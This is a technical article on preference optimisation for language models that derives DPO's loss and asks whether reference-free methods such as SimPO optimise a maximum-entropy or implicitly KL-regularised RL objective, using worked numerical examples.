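# Which reinforcement learning objective, if any, does reference-free preference optimisation optimise?

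## How DPO derives its loss, and what dropping the reference model leaves open

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given responses. Each preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for winning, l for losing). The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model to the pairs, then uses reinforcement learning (RL) to train the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. In this setting the language model is called a policy, written π(y|x), because it assigns a probability to every response y to a prompt x.

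Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses neither a reward model nor RL. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a classification loss on the preference pairs has the same solution as the RL problem. The loss involves the policy being trained and a reference policy, π_ref, which is frozen and is usually a copy of the model that training starts from.

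Other methods leave out the reference policy and score a response by the policy's own likelihood. The best known is SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization). In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared it with DPO on several open models, and it scored up to 6.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 points higher on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a strong language model judges answers to open-ended requests. However, SimPO was published without a proof, like DPO's, that its loss solves a stated RL problem. Researchers still dispute which RL objective, if any, SimPO and similar methods maximise. In their answers, they all borrow from DPO's derivation or reject part of it, so the derivation has to come first.

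### The reward behind a preference

DPO starts from an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in reward:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a probability of 1/2 of being preferred. A reward difference of ln 2 raises the probability for the higher-reward response to 2/3, and a difference of 2 ln 2 raises it to 4/5. RLHF trains the reward model by minimising −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) over the collected pairs.

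Preferences cannot fully determine the reward, because they depend only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference. Rafailov and colleagues therefore call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and this equivalence makes DPO possible.

### The RL problem

Once there is a reward, the policy should collect as much of it as possible without straying too far from where it began. KL-regularised RL puts this as a single quantity to maximise:

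E[ r(x,y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself generates. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The constant β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: a learned reward is accurate only near the responses it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

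The usual way to solve this problem is to repeatedly sample responses from the policy, score them, and update the policy with an RL algorithm, which is slow and often unstable. But the problem also has a closed-form solution.

### From the RL problem to the loss

Take a single prompt. The quantity to maximise is the average, over responses drawn from π, of

r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ).

Writing r as β log exp(r/β) moves the reward inside the logarithm, and the expression becomes

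−β log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ] ).

The term in square brackets is positive for every response the reference policy can produce, but it does not add up to one, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing by its sum over all responses, the partition function Z(x), makes it one:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

In terms of π_r, the objective for this prompt equals β log Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ π_r ). The policy affects only the second term, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the best policy is π_r, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

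Earlier work had this formula already. It was of little practical use, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. DPO's step is to read the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The intractable term now depends on the prompt alone. It is the kind of term the Bradley-Terry model ignores, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another:

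p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β log[ π_r(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ] − β log[ π_r(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ] ).

This equation ties human preferences directly to the optimal policy, with no reward left in it. DPO puts a trainable policy π in the place of π_r and fits it by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the average over preference pairs of

−log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

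DPO replaces the reward with the score β log(π/π_ref), an implicit reward computed from the policy's likelihoods. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent reward functions contains a member of this form, so the loss can express any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model could.

Each step along the DPO gradient raises the log-likelihood of y_w and lowers that of y_l, multiplied by a weight that is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round. Since π_ref is frozen, it enters the gradient only through this weight, so it affects the size of each pair's contribution but not its direction. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight, the language model could degenerate.

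### An example with three responses

Suppose β = 1 and a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. Their rewards are 2 ln 2, ln 2 and 0, so the exponentials of the rewards are 4, 2 and 1. The reference policy gives the worst response, C, a probability of 0.8.

| Response | Reward | π_ref | π_ref × exp(reward) | Optimal policy | Implicit reward at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
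| A | 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2/7 | 1.050 |
| B | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1/7 | 0.357 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4/7 | −0.336 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 1.4, and dividing each entry by 1.4 gives the optimal policy. Each implicit reward is lower than the true reward by ln 1.4, or about 0.336, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The differences between implicit rewards therefore equal the true differences. A's reward is higher than B's by ln 2, so people prefer A to B two times out of three.

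The optimal policy still produces C more often than A and B together, because the objective penalises distance from the reference policy, which produced C most often. The objective's value is 0.336 at the optimum and 0.208 for the unchanged reference policy. A policy that always answered A would get the highest reward, 1.386, but its KL penalty of ln 10, or about 2.303, would reduce the objective to −0.916.

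So the optimal policy's implicit rewards rank the responses A, B, C, while its probabilities rank them C, A, B. Scoring responses by probability alone would make this optimal policy look badly trained.

### SimPO's loss

SimPO is such a method. Meng and colleagues replace DPO's implicit reward with the policy's average log-likelihood per token, a score they chose because it is close to the one that guides generation. The loss for a pair is

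−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. Strip out the division by length and the γ, and what remains is DPO's loss with the two π_ref terms deleted. Those two features are SimPO's additions.

Length normalisation divides a response's log-likelihood by |y|, its length in tokens. The log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, and each token makes it more negative. If every token has probability 1/2, a 20-token response has a log-likelihood of about −13.9 and a 40-token response about −27.7, but both average about −0.69 per token. Meng and colleagues argue that with the raw sum, training could give a longer preferred response the higher score only by inflating the probabilities of long sequences.

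The target margin, γ, is a fixed amount by which the preferred response's score should exceed the rejected one's. When the gap is exactly γ, the formula gives the human choice a probability of 1/2, so a pair that the policy ranks correctly but by less than γ has a loss above log 2. The idea comes from classification, where a wider margin between two classes often helps a classifier on new data. For one of their models, trained from Mistral-7B, Meng and colleagues set β to 2.0 and γ to 1.6. To meet the target, the preferred response's average log-likelihood per token must then exceed the rejected one's by 0.8, which makes its tokens about 2.2 times as probable on (geometric) average.

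This loss has no KL penalty and does not refer to the model that training started from. To keep the policy from drifting, Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, preference data from many domains, and the tendency of large models to learn new things without forgetting old ones. They found that the KL divergence from the starting model stayed reasonably small. However, none of these three safeguards is part of the loss, or of any other formula from which an objective could be recovered.

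The three-response example shows that SimPO does not optimise the KL-regularised RL objective with this reference policy. Suppose A, B and C are equally long. At DPO's optimum, C is twice as likely as A, although people prefer A to C four times out of five. Swapping the probabilities of A and C would lower SimPO's average loss, so DPO's optimum does not minimise that loss.

### Its relatives

Reference-free losses existed before SimPO, and not all such losses were derived by removing part of DPO. Two of them appeared in the same spring as DPO.

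Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, rank several responses to a prompt by average log-likelihood and penalise every pair in the wrong order. They left out a margin because results were good without one and tuning it took time. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, do use a margin, on raw log-likelihoods. (Their formula contains a symbol y_ref, which is a target text for the model to imitate and not a reference policy.)

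Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) started from DPO when they developed Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) to train translation models. They wanted to avoid running a second model, which doubles both memory use and processing time. Meng and colleagues later measured a smaller difference, with SimPO using about 20% less run time and 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), also from 2024, compares the odds of the two responses, p/(1 − p), where p is the exponential of the average log-likelihood.

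| Method | Comparison of the two responses | Length normalisation | Margin | SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Hinge loss on log-likelihoods | Yes | No | Yes |
| SLiC-HF | Hinge loss on log-likelihoods | No | Yes | Yes |
| CPO | Logistic loss on log-likelihoods | No | No | Yes |
| ORPO | Logistic loss on log-odds | Yes | No | Yes |
| SimPO | Logistic loss on log-likelihoods | Yes | Yes | No |

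A hinge loss is zero once the preferred response outscores the rejected one by the required margin, whereas a logistic loss, −log σ, is always positive.

As the last column shows, every method here except SimPO also trains the policy to imitate good responses, and this extra term partly replaces the reference policy. Zhao and colleagues say their SFT term keeps the model close to its starting point, much as a KL penalty would, without a second copy of the weights. Xu and colleagues derive theirs from a constraint that the policy stay close to the distribution of preferred responses. SimPO's loss consists only of the comparison between two responses, so it is the clearest case for studying what that comparison optimises.

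### What would count as an answer

It is easy to say loosely that a loss "is really" some RL objective. The claim needs a test that it could fail.

An RL objective here means the expected reward of the policy's own responses, plus or minus a term that depends on the policy but not on the reward, such as the KL penalty. The population minimiser of a loss is the policy that minimises it given unlimited preference data on every pair of responses and a fully flexible model. A loss corresponds to an RL objective if, for every reward function, its population minimiser is the policy that maximises that objective.

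DPO passes this test. With unlimited data, its average loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted preference probability equals the true one. For this to happen on every pair, differences in implicit reward must equal differences in true reward. Each response's ratio π/π_ref is then proportional to exp(r/β), and because the probabilities add up to one, π_r is the only policy that fits. The argument holds for any r.

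Without the words "for every reward function", almost any policy could pass as optimal, because the reference policy could be chosen to fit it after seeing the rewards. For instance, a policy that ignores the preferences in the example and gives A, B and C a third each is optimal under KL-regularised RL if the reference policy is 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, since multiplying these probabilities by 4, 2 and 1 makes them equal. The regulariser therefore has to be fixed first, and must then give the right answer whatever the rewards are.

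One weaker claim common in the literature is that a loss resembles an objective, or belongs in a family with losses that have one. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, class SimPO as a Bradley-Terry method with the target margin as its regulariser, and present it, DPO and other methods as instances of one general loss. But both halves of that general loss contain π_ref, which is absent from SimPO's loss, and their theorem on special cases covers DPO and two other methods but not SimPO. The scheme is useful for sorting methods, but it does not establish which policy SimPO's loss favours or what that policy maximises.

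The other weaker claim is that one loss bounds another, which Xu and colleagues prove for CPO's comparison term. If DPO's reference policy exactly reproduced the distribution of preferred responses, DPO's loss plus a constant would never exceed the loss with no reference policy. Reducing the reference-free loss therefore lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss. The two losses can still have their minima at different policies, because the gap between them can vary from one policy to the next.

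The test sets aside real training, where even DPO's correspondence with the RL objective can fail. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO's derivation assumes the policy can take any form, but in actual training the model's architecture, early stopping or weight decay always limits the policy. They prove that under such limits the DPO and RL solutions can differ. In a small simulation with three responses, the two solutions almost matched without a weight penalty and diverged widely as the penalty grew.

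Hu and colleagues also describe a problem with the data. Many public datasets hold one pair per prompt, with one label, so the recorded preference for y_w is 100%, which no finite difference in reward can produce. The loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability goes to zero, and the minimiser no longer depends on the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Strict correspondence is therefore a property of ideal minimisers, and claims about how trained models behave need separate evidence. Strict correspondence is still the right thing to check first, because a loss that lacks it even under ideal conditions has no RL objective for training to approximate.

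When SimPO appeared, nobody had shown that its loss corresponds to a reinforcement learning objective. Meng and colleagues list this among the method's limitations, writing that "a more rigorous theoretical analysis is necessary" to understand why it works. More than a year later, *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) still described SimPO as lacking a theoretical foundation comparable to DPO's, and offered one.

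Theirs is one of three current answers. It builds on a proof by Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, and holds that SimPO is fundamentally maximum-entropy RL, which rewards the policy for keeping its probabilities spread out rather than for staying near a reference. A second answer is that a reference policy is still there implicitly, such as the uniform one Xu and colleagues started from. The third is that no RL objective underlies the loss, and that SimPO is, as designed, a classifier of preference pairs whose score was chosen to match how models generate text.

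## The view that it is maximum-entropy RL

Maximum-entropy RL replaces the penalty for leaving a reference policy with a bonus for unpredictability. The quantity to maximise is

E[ r(x,y) ] + β H(π),

where H(π), the entropy of the policy, is the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses. A policy that always gives the same response has an entropy of zero. One that spreads its probability evenly over N responses has an entropy of log N, the most that N responses allow. RL researchers used this objective long before anyone trained language models on preferences, because the bonus keeps a policy exploring and stops it from staking everything on one action. It contains no reference policy, which makes it the natural candidate for what a reference-free loss optimises.

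### From reward plus entropy to a loss

Liu and colleagues repeat DPO's derivation with this objective in place of the KL-regularised one. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average, over responses drawn from π, of

r(x,y) − β log π(y|x).

With Z(x) = Σ exp(r(x,y)/β), summed over all responses, the same steps as before turn the objective into

β log Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ π* ), where π*(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

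The KL term is zero only at π*, so π* is the unique optimal policy. It is the normalised exponential of the reward, whereas in DPO the exponential of the reward reweights a reference policy.

Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log π*(y|x) + β log Z(x). As in DPO, Z(x) cancels from the Bradley-Terry model:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β log π*(y₁|x) − β log π*(y₂|x) ).

Fitting a trainable policy to this by maximum likelihood means minimising

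−log σ( β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) ).

We call this the bare likelihood loss. It is the comparison term of CPO, and also SimPO's loss without length normalisation or the target margin. The derivation never includes a reference model, so none has to be removed.

If there are finitely many possible responses, the bare likelihood loss passes the same test as DPO, and by the same argument. Its population minimiser is π*, whatever the reward function. This result is stronger than the upper bound that Xu and colleagues proved for CPO, since it locates the minimum.

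Liu and colleagues also show that dropping the reference does not limit which preferences the loss can represent. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward function gives an equivalent one of the form β log π.

### The three responses again

The earlier example, again with β = 1, comes out differently without the reference policy.

| Response | Reward | exp(reward) | Optimal policy | β log π at the optimum |
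|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.386 | 4 | 4/7 | −0.560 |
| B | 0.693 | 2 | 2/7 | −1.253 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1/7 | −1.946 |

The exponentials add up to Z = 7, and each score in the last column is the reward minus ln 7 (about 1.946). People prefer A to B two times out of three, and the policy produces A twice as often as B.

DPO's optimum for the same rewards was 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. The new policy has the same three probabilities in a different order, so the two policies have the same entropy, about 0.956. But the new policy has an expected reward of 0.990, compared with 0.495 for DPO's. On the maximum-entropy objective, the new policy scores 1.946, DPO's scores 1.451, and a policy that always answers A scores 1.386. The constant β sets how sharply the policy favours the best response. Halving it changes the weights from 4, 2 and 1 to 16, 4 and 1, which raises A's probability from 57% to 76%.

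At a maximum-entropy optimum, a response with a higher reward always has a higher probability. Meng and colleagues chose SimPO's score to get this agreement, which DPO's objective does not provide. A good part of the maximum-entropy view's appeal is that it accounts for the feature they cared about most.

### The extension to SimPO

Çağatan and Akgün apply the result to SimPO, under the heading "SimPO is the Maximum Entropy RL". Their derivation follows the same steps, and they consider it important because Z(x) cancels. In their view, a loss without a reference model needs no other justification, because it follows from entropy regularisation just as DPO's loss follows from a KL penalty.

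They say that SimPO inherits DPO's theoretical guarantees, and prove a version of each for maximum-entropy RL. For example, they prove that each class of equivalent rewards has only one member of the form β log π. If two policies' scores differed only by a function of the prompt, one policy would be a constant multiple of the other for each prompt. Since both policies' probabilities sum to one, that constant must be one, so the policies are identical. They also extend the derivation from pairs to full rankings of several responses, where Z(x) again cancels.

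This derivation does not produce length normalisation or the target margin, which Çağatan and Akgün call "post-hoc empirical modifications". They compare them to length-normalised DPO, which also adds a practical fix to a finished derivation. In their view, the additions improve stability and leave the connection with maximum-entropy RL intact.

Çağatan and Akgün prove their result only for the bare likelihood loss, for which Liu and colleagues had already established it. The theorems concern scores of the form β log π, and where the SimPO loss is supposed to appear, the appendix describes the derived loss as SimPO's without the margin and length normalisation. Çağatan and Akgün assert that the result also holds for SimPO without proving it.

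Their reasons for the two additions also fit the heading poorly. They say that length normalisation is necessary because a loss on raw log-likelihoods invites severe exploitation of length. In DPO, the reference policy's log-likelihoods help to offset this. They describe the margin as a fixed substitute for the varying margin that DPO gets from its reference policy. So both additions make up for the missing reference, which the entropy bonus evidently does not do by itself.

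### Preferences as regret

A different route to log π alone predates SimPO and comes from robotics. It starts by questioning most methods' assumption that people compare two stretches of behaviour by adding up the rewards collected in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found this implausible. Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both sum to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will be indifferent between them. In another of their examples, a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit has a higher sum than a car that escapes the wall with a scrape.

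They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Its definition takes three steps:

- The value of a state, V*(s), is the total future reward that an optimal policy expects from there. Q*(s,a) is the same total if the agent takes action a first and behaves optimally afterwards.
- The advantage of an action is A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s). In ordinary RL it is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other.
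- The regret of a stretch of behaviour is minus the sum of its advantages.

The probability of preferring one stretch to another is then σ of the other's regret minus its own.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on the choices of online workers who compared short clips from a grid-based delivery game, in which players gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for running into a sheep. The regret model predicted the workers' preferences better, and the reward functions it yielded led to policies closer to what people wanted. This is fair evidence about how people judge movement, where a viewer can see whether an agent is heading the right way, but weaker evidence about how they judge written answers, which they usually read to the end.

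Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL), combined regret with maximum entropy. When the objective includes an entropy bonus at every step, V* and Q* include the future bonuses too. Choosing an action in a given state is then the same problem as choosing a response to a prompt, with Q*(s,a) in place of the reward, so the optimal policy is

π*(a|s) = exp(Q*(s,a)/β) / Σ exp(Q*(s,a′)/β),

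where the sum runs over all actions a′. The value V*(s) is β times the logarithm of that sum. Taking logarithms gives

β log π*(a|s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = A*(s,a).

The log-probability of an action is its advantage divided by β. If people judge by advantages, a policy's log-probabilities, multiplied by β, can replace those advantages. The CPL loss for two stretches of behaviour is then −log σ of the difference between their summed β log π. The general version also discounts later steps. Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited preferences of this kind and a flexible enough policy, minimising the loss recovers the optimal policy for the reward behind the preferences.

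They add that CPL learns a policy that is optimal for some reward function, however little data it has. This is true but uninformative, because every policy that gives each action some probability is optimal for the reward β log π. Only the theorem about unlimited data bears on correspondence.

### When the two versions agree

When CPL is applied to text, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The token log-probabilities of a response add up to log π(y|x), so without discounting, the CPL loss on two whole responses to a prompt is exactly the bare likelihood loss.

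This is no coincidence. Adding a token to a text leads to exactly one new state, so the advantage of a token is its own reward plus the value of the new state minus the value of the old one. When these are summed along a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

sum of advantages = r(x,y) − V*(x),

since nothing follows a finished response and its final value is zero. The last term depends on the prompt alone and cancels when people compare two responses to it. In fact V*(x) equals β log Z(x), so the token-level derivation recovers the earlier formula for the optimal policy. Knox and colleagues note the general condition: regret and summed reward predict the same preferences when both stretches begin in the same state, run to the end, and involve no chance.

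Suppose that, of the three responses, A and B begin with the same token, p, and C begins with q. All reward arrives at the end, and β is 1. The value after p is ln(4 + 2) = ln 6, the value after q is ln 1 = 0, and the value of the prompt is ln 7. The optimal policy therefore generates p with probability 6/7 and then completes A with probability 4/6, so the probability of A is 4/7. The two advantages are ln(6/7) = −0.154 and ln(4/6) = −0.405, and their sum, −0.560, is the log-likelihood of A from the table.

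If people see only the first token, however, the two models make different predictions. The summed-reward model predicts indifference, because neither p nor q has received any reward yet. The regret model predicts that people prefer p six times out of seven, because p leads to better answers. The models can also differ when the stretches begin from different prompts, or when something random happens between steps, such as a user replying in the middle of a conversation. In such cases CPL's derivation still leads to a loss in log π alone, but the whole-response derivation does not apply. SimPO trains on pairs of complete responses to the same prompt, and in that setting the regret model gives a second interpretation of the bare likelihood loss but no new result.

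Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on simulated robot-arm tasks. With one comparison per pair of clips and no camera images, it beat the other methods, including one that learned a reward and then ran RL, on five of six tasks. These preferences were synthetic, computed from the regret model that CPL assumes. With human preferences the results were mixed. CPL outscored the better of two RL-based methods by 109 to 89 on a simulated hopping task, but scored 48 against 77 on a walking task. In the main experiments the loss also included an extra constant to keep the policy close to the data, so those results do not show how the bare loss performs.

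### A dispute about regret

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that CPL's score is not really regret. Regret should compare the best achievable result with what the policy that produced the behaviour would achieve. CPL instead uses Q*, which assumes optimal behaviour after every action, and so treats all the data as if the optimal policy had generated them. When the data come from policies of different quality, this assumption can lead the learner to mistake a policy's weakness for bad luck.

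They derive a corrected score. For each action it is

β [ log π*(a|s) − D ],

where D is the expected sum, over the later steps, of the KL divergence of the behaving policy from the optimal one. No reference policy is needed to define it. On robot-arm data from a mixture of policies with success rates of 20% and 50%, their method had a higher success rate than CPL on all six tasks.

For language models, the strength of the objection depends on whether an action is a whole response or a single token. If it is a whole response, nothing follows it, so D is zero and the score is again β log π. If it is a token, D is generally nonzero, and CPL's loss is correct only if the judge scores each token as though the best possible continuation came next. The whole-response derivation is therefore a safer basis for the maximum-entropy view, although the token-level derivation is more general.

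Cho and colleagues also work out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal under maximum entropy. Without discounting, the reward for a token must equal β log π*(a|s), plus some function b of the current state, minus the same function of the next state. The function b is arbitrary, so a policy does not determine the reward of each token. But when the rewards are summed over a whole response, the b terms cancel in sequence, as the values did, and leave only a constant that depends on the prompt. A policy's log-likelihood therefore determines the reward of a complete response up to that constant, and this is all we can learn from preferences between complete responses.

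### Reading a reward from the model's outputs

The same cancellation underlies an argument from inverse RL, the problem of inferring a reward from observed behaviour. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, use this argument to justify Preference-Aligned Distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a larger model's preferences. The argument starts by treating a language model's logits as Q-values with β = 1. Logits are the raw scores that the model assigns to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities.

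Write f_t for the logit of the token chosen at step t, and Z_t for the sum of the exponentials of all the logits at that step. The log-probability of the token is f_t − log Z_t. In maximum-entropy RL, a Q-value is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, which here is log Z_{t+1}. The reward for the token must therefore be f_t − log Z_{t+1}. Adding up these rewards along a response gives

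r(x,y) = log π(y|x) + log Z_1.

All the other partition functions cancel, and Z_1 depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of any comparison. Gu and colleagues then divide by the number of tokens to avoid length bias, which gives SimPO's score without its scaling constant. As with Çağatan and Akgün, this division does not follow from the derivation.

A more basic limit of this argument is that it applies to any language model, however it was trained, because one can always find a reward that fits the model. Applied to DPO's optimum in the three-response example, it would assign the highest reward to C, the most probable response and the one that people like least. Connecting the reward with human preferences still requires the Bradley-Terry model and the data, as in the derivation by Liu and colleagues.

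Gu and colleagues do not rely on likelihood alone either. They point out that a model may assign a much higher probability to "pros and cons" than to "cons and pros", although the two phrases mean the same thing. Before training the small model, they therefore adjust the large model's scores using its answers to multiple-choice questions about which response is better.

### What the optimum would look like

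At a maximum-entropy optimum, responses with equal rewards have equal probabilities. If "pros and cons" and "cons and pros" had equal rewards, the optimal policy would write each equally often. That is harmless for two phrases, but the same rule covers every string of tokens the model could produce, nearly all of which are nonsense.

Suppose that one response has a reward of 10, a million others have a reward of 0, and β is 1. In a direct comparison, people would choose a bad response over the good one only about once in 22,000 times. In the optimal policy, the good response has a weight of e^10, or about 22,026, while the bad responses have a weight of 1 each, or 1,000,000 in total. The good response therefore gets about 2.2% of the probability, so the policy gives a bad response about 98% of the time even though it agrees fully with the preferences.

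DPO's objective avoids this if the reference policy is sensible. Suppose the reference policy gives the good response a probability of 0.01 and shares the remaining 0.99 among the million bad ones. The weights become 220 for the good response and 0.99 for the bad ones combined, so the good response gets 99.6% of the probability. Bad responses count in proportion to their probability under the reference policy, so a large number of them does no harm by itself.

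A million is also a very small number of strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100 strings of 100 tokens, or about e^1082. At β = 1, a single good response would need a reward about 1,082 higher than that of the others to get half the probability.

The required gap in reward is still large if a prompt has many good answers. If ten of the 50,000 tokens at every position would keep the response good, there are 10^100 good responses, or about e^230, and the gap would have to be about 852. The required gap shrinks in proportion to β, so at β = 0.01 it is about 8.5. But it also grows with length, and at 1,000 tokens β would have to be 0.001 to bring the gap back to 8.5.

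Without a limit on length, Z(x) is infinite however small β is, provided rewards are bounded, because there are infinitely many strings and each has a weight above some fixed positive number. The formula for the optimal policy then doesn't define a probability distribution. The objective has no maximum either, because a policy can always gain entropy by spreading out over longer strings. The bare likelihood loss also has no population minimiser in this case, because no probability distribution can give infinitely many responses the likelihood ratios that the preferences require. Z(x) would converge if reward fell with length by more than about 10.8β per token for this vocabulary, but the preference data don't guarantee that.

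Real systems do cap the length, which makes Z(x) finite again, but the optimal policy then depends on the cap. With a cap of 100 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many strings of exactly 100 tokens as there are shorter ones, so an optimal policy would nearly always use all 100 tokens unless the rewards strongly favoured brevity. When Çağatan and Akgün train with an entropy bonus directly, they divide the bonus by the length of the response, because longer responses would otherwise raise it trivially.

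As the theorem states, the bare likelihood loss and the maximum-entropy objective have the same optimum for any finite set of responses. But for language, this optimum would be a useless model at ordinary values of β, so their equivalence cannot explain why training on such a loss produces a good model.

### The reply that training never gets there

Defenders of the view can answer that no one trains a model to this optimum. Training starts from a fluent model that already gives nonsense a negligible probability, proceeds in small steps, and stops after a few passes over the data. Çağatan and Akgün attribute SimPO's success partly to such conditions, citing the limits that a fixed dataset sets and writing that a controlled learning rate "can act as an anchor".

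The reply is right as a description of training, and an example from Hejna and colleagues shows why. There are three actions, and the data compare only the first two, which people prefer equally often. The loss is at its minimum whenever the first two actions are equally probable, whether the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 or 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The third action's probability does not affect the loss because no comparison includes that action. Similarly, a dataset of fluent responses includes no nonsense strings, so no term in the loss raises their probability, and a model that starts out fluent can stay fluent.

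No term in the loss lowers the probability of actions outside the data. Hejna and colleagues regard this as a defect and correct it by giving the log-probabilities of the rejected behaviour less weight than those of the preferred behaviour. Raising both by the same amount then reduces the loss, which favours policies that keep their probability on actions in the data. They also usually begin by training the policy to imitate the data. Neither measure follows from the objective of maximising reward plus entropy.

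DPO's loss compares only the responses in the dataset, so it too leaves the probabilities of unseen strings undetermined. KL-regularised RL would keep an unseen string rare if the reference policy rarely generates it, whereas maximum-entropy RL would make it as common as any other string with the same reward. Stopping DPO early may reduce the reward the model achieves, but a model trained for maximum entropy remains usable only if training stops early.

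The reply is therefore a larger concession than it seems. With rewards between 0 and 10, β = 1 and responses of 100 tokens, a policy that picks tokens at random has an entropy of 1,082, so its objective value is at least 1,082. A fluent policy that chooses evenly among ten sensible tokens at each position has an entropy of 230 and scores at most 240, less than a quarter of the random policy's score. A model that stays fluent throughout training thus remains among policies that score far below random text on this objective, rather than stopping just short of the maximum-entropy optimum.

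A small β would reverse that ranking, but practitioners have chosen large values. Liu and colleagues got their best results with the bare likelihood loss at β = 100. At that value, good responses in the example with ten sensible tokens would need a reward advantage of about 85,000. Entropy also cannot stop a policy from drifting. As Çağatan and Akgün observe, a KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference and so pulls it back, while an entropy bonus gives a response more reward as its probability shrinks.

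The maximum-entropy view correctly describes the relative probabilities of the responses that the data compare, because training on the bare likelihood loss fits their likelihood ratios to people's preferences. The probabilities of all other responses depend on the starting model, the learning rate and when training stops. DPO's objective includes the starting model as π_ref, but the maximum-entropy objective, reward plus entropy, has no term for it.

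## The view that a reference policy is still there, unstated

Another way to supply the missing objective is to keep KL-regularised RL and look for a reference policy that turns DPO's loss into the reference-free one. If such a policy exists, the loss inherits DPO's whole derivation. The search is easier than it sounds, because a reference policy does very little inside DPO's loss. Rearranging the loss for a pair gives

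−log σ( β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) − m ), where m = β log π_ref(y_w|x) − β log π_ref(y_l|x).

The reference enters only through m, a margin that varies from pair to pair. Kyunghyun Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, points out that m is negative whenever the reference gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, and that the trained policy then need not rank the pair correctly. In the three-response example, A is preferred to C, but the reference gives A a probability of 0.1 and C a probability of 0.8, so m = ln(0.1/0.8) = −2.08. DPO's optimum makes A half as likely as C, a log ratio of −0.69. This is 1.39 above m, which equals the difference in reward.

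SimPO also has a margin, γ, but it is the same for every pair. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) treats this as a difference in kind, because SimPO's margin does not refer to a fixed model. On the view in this section, γ instead reflects an unstated reference policy, and CPO, which has no margin, has an unstated reference that favours neither response.

### The theorem behind CPO

Xu and colleagues reach CPO's comparison term, the bare likelihood loss, by making the reference uniform, so that m is zero and there is no second model to run. Their justification, Theorem 1, is the bound on DPO's loss from the first section, in which the reference is an ideal policy, π_w, that matches the preferred responses. For a single pair, write a for π(y_w|x)^β, b for π(y_l|x)^β and c for π_w(y_l|x)^β. The proof then takes three steps:

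1. It sets π_w(y_w|x) to 1, which makes the DPO loss −log[ ac/(ac + b) ].
2. It adds log c, which does not depend on the policy being trained. The result is log[ (ac + b)/a ].
3. Since c is at most 1, this is no greater than log[ (a + b)/a ], which is the bare likelihood loss.

Averaging over pairs gives the theorem, with the mean of log c as its constant.

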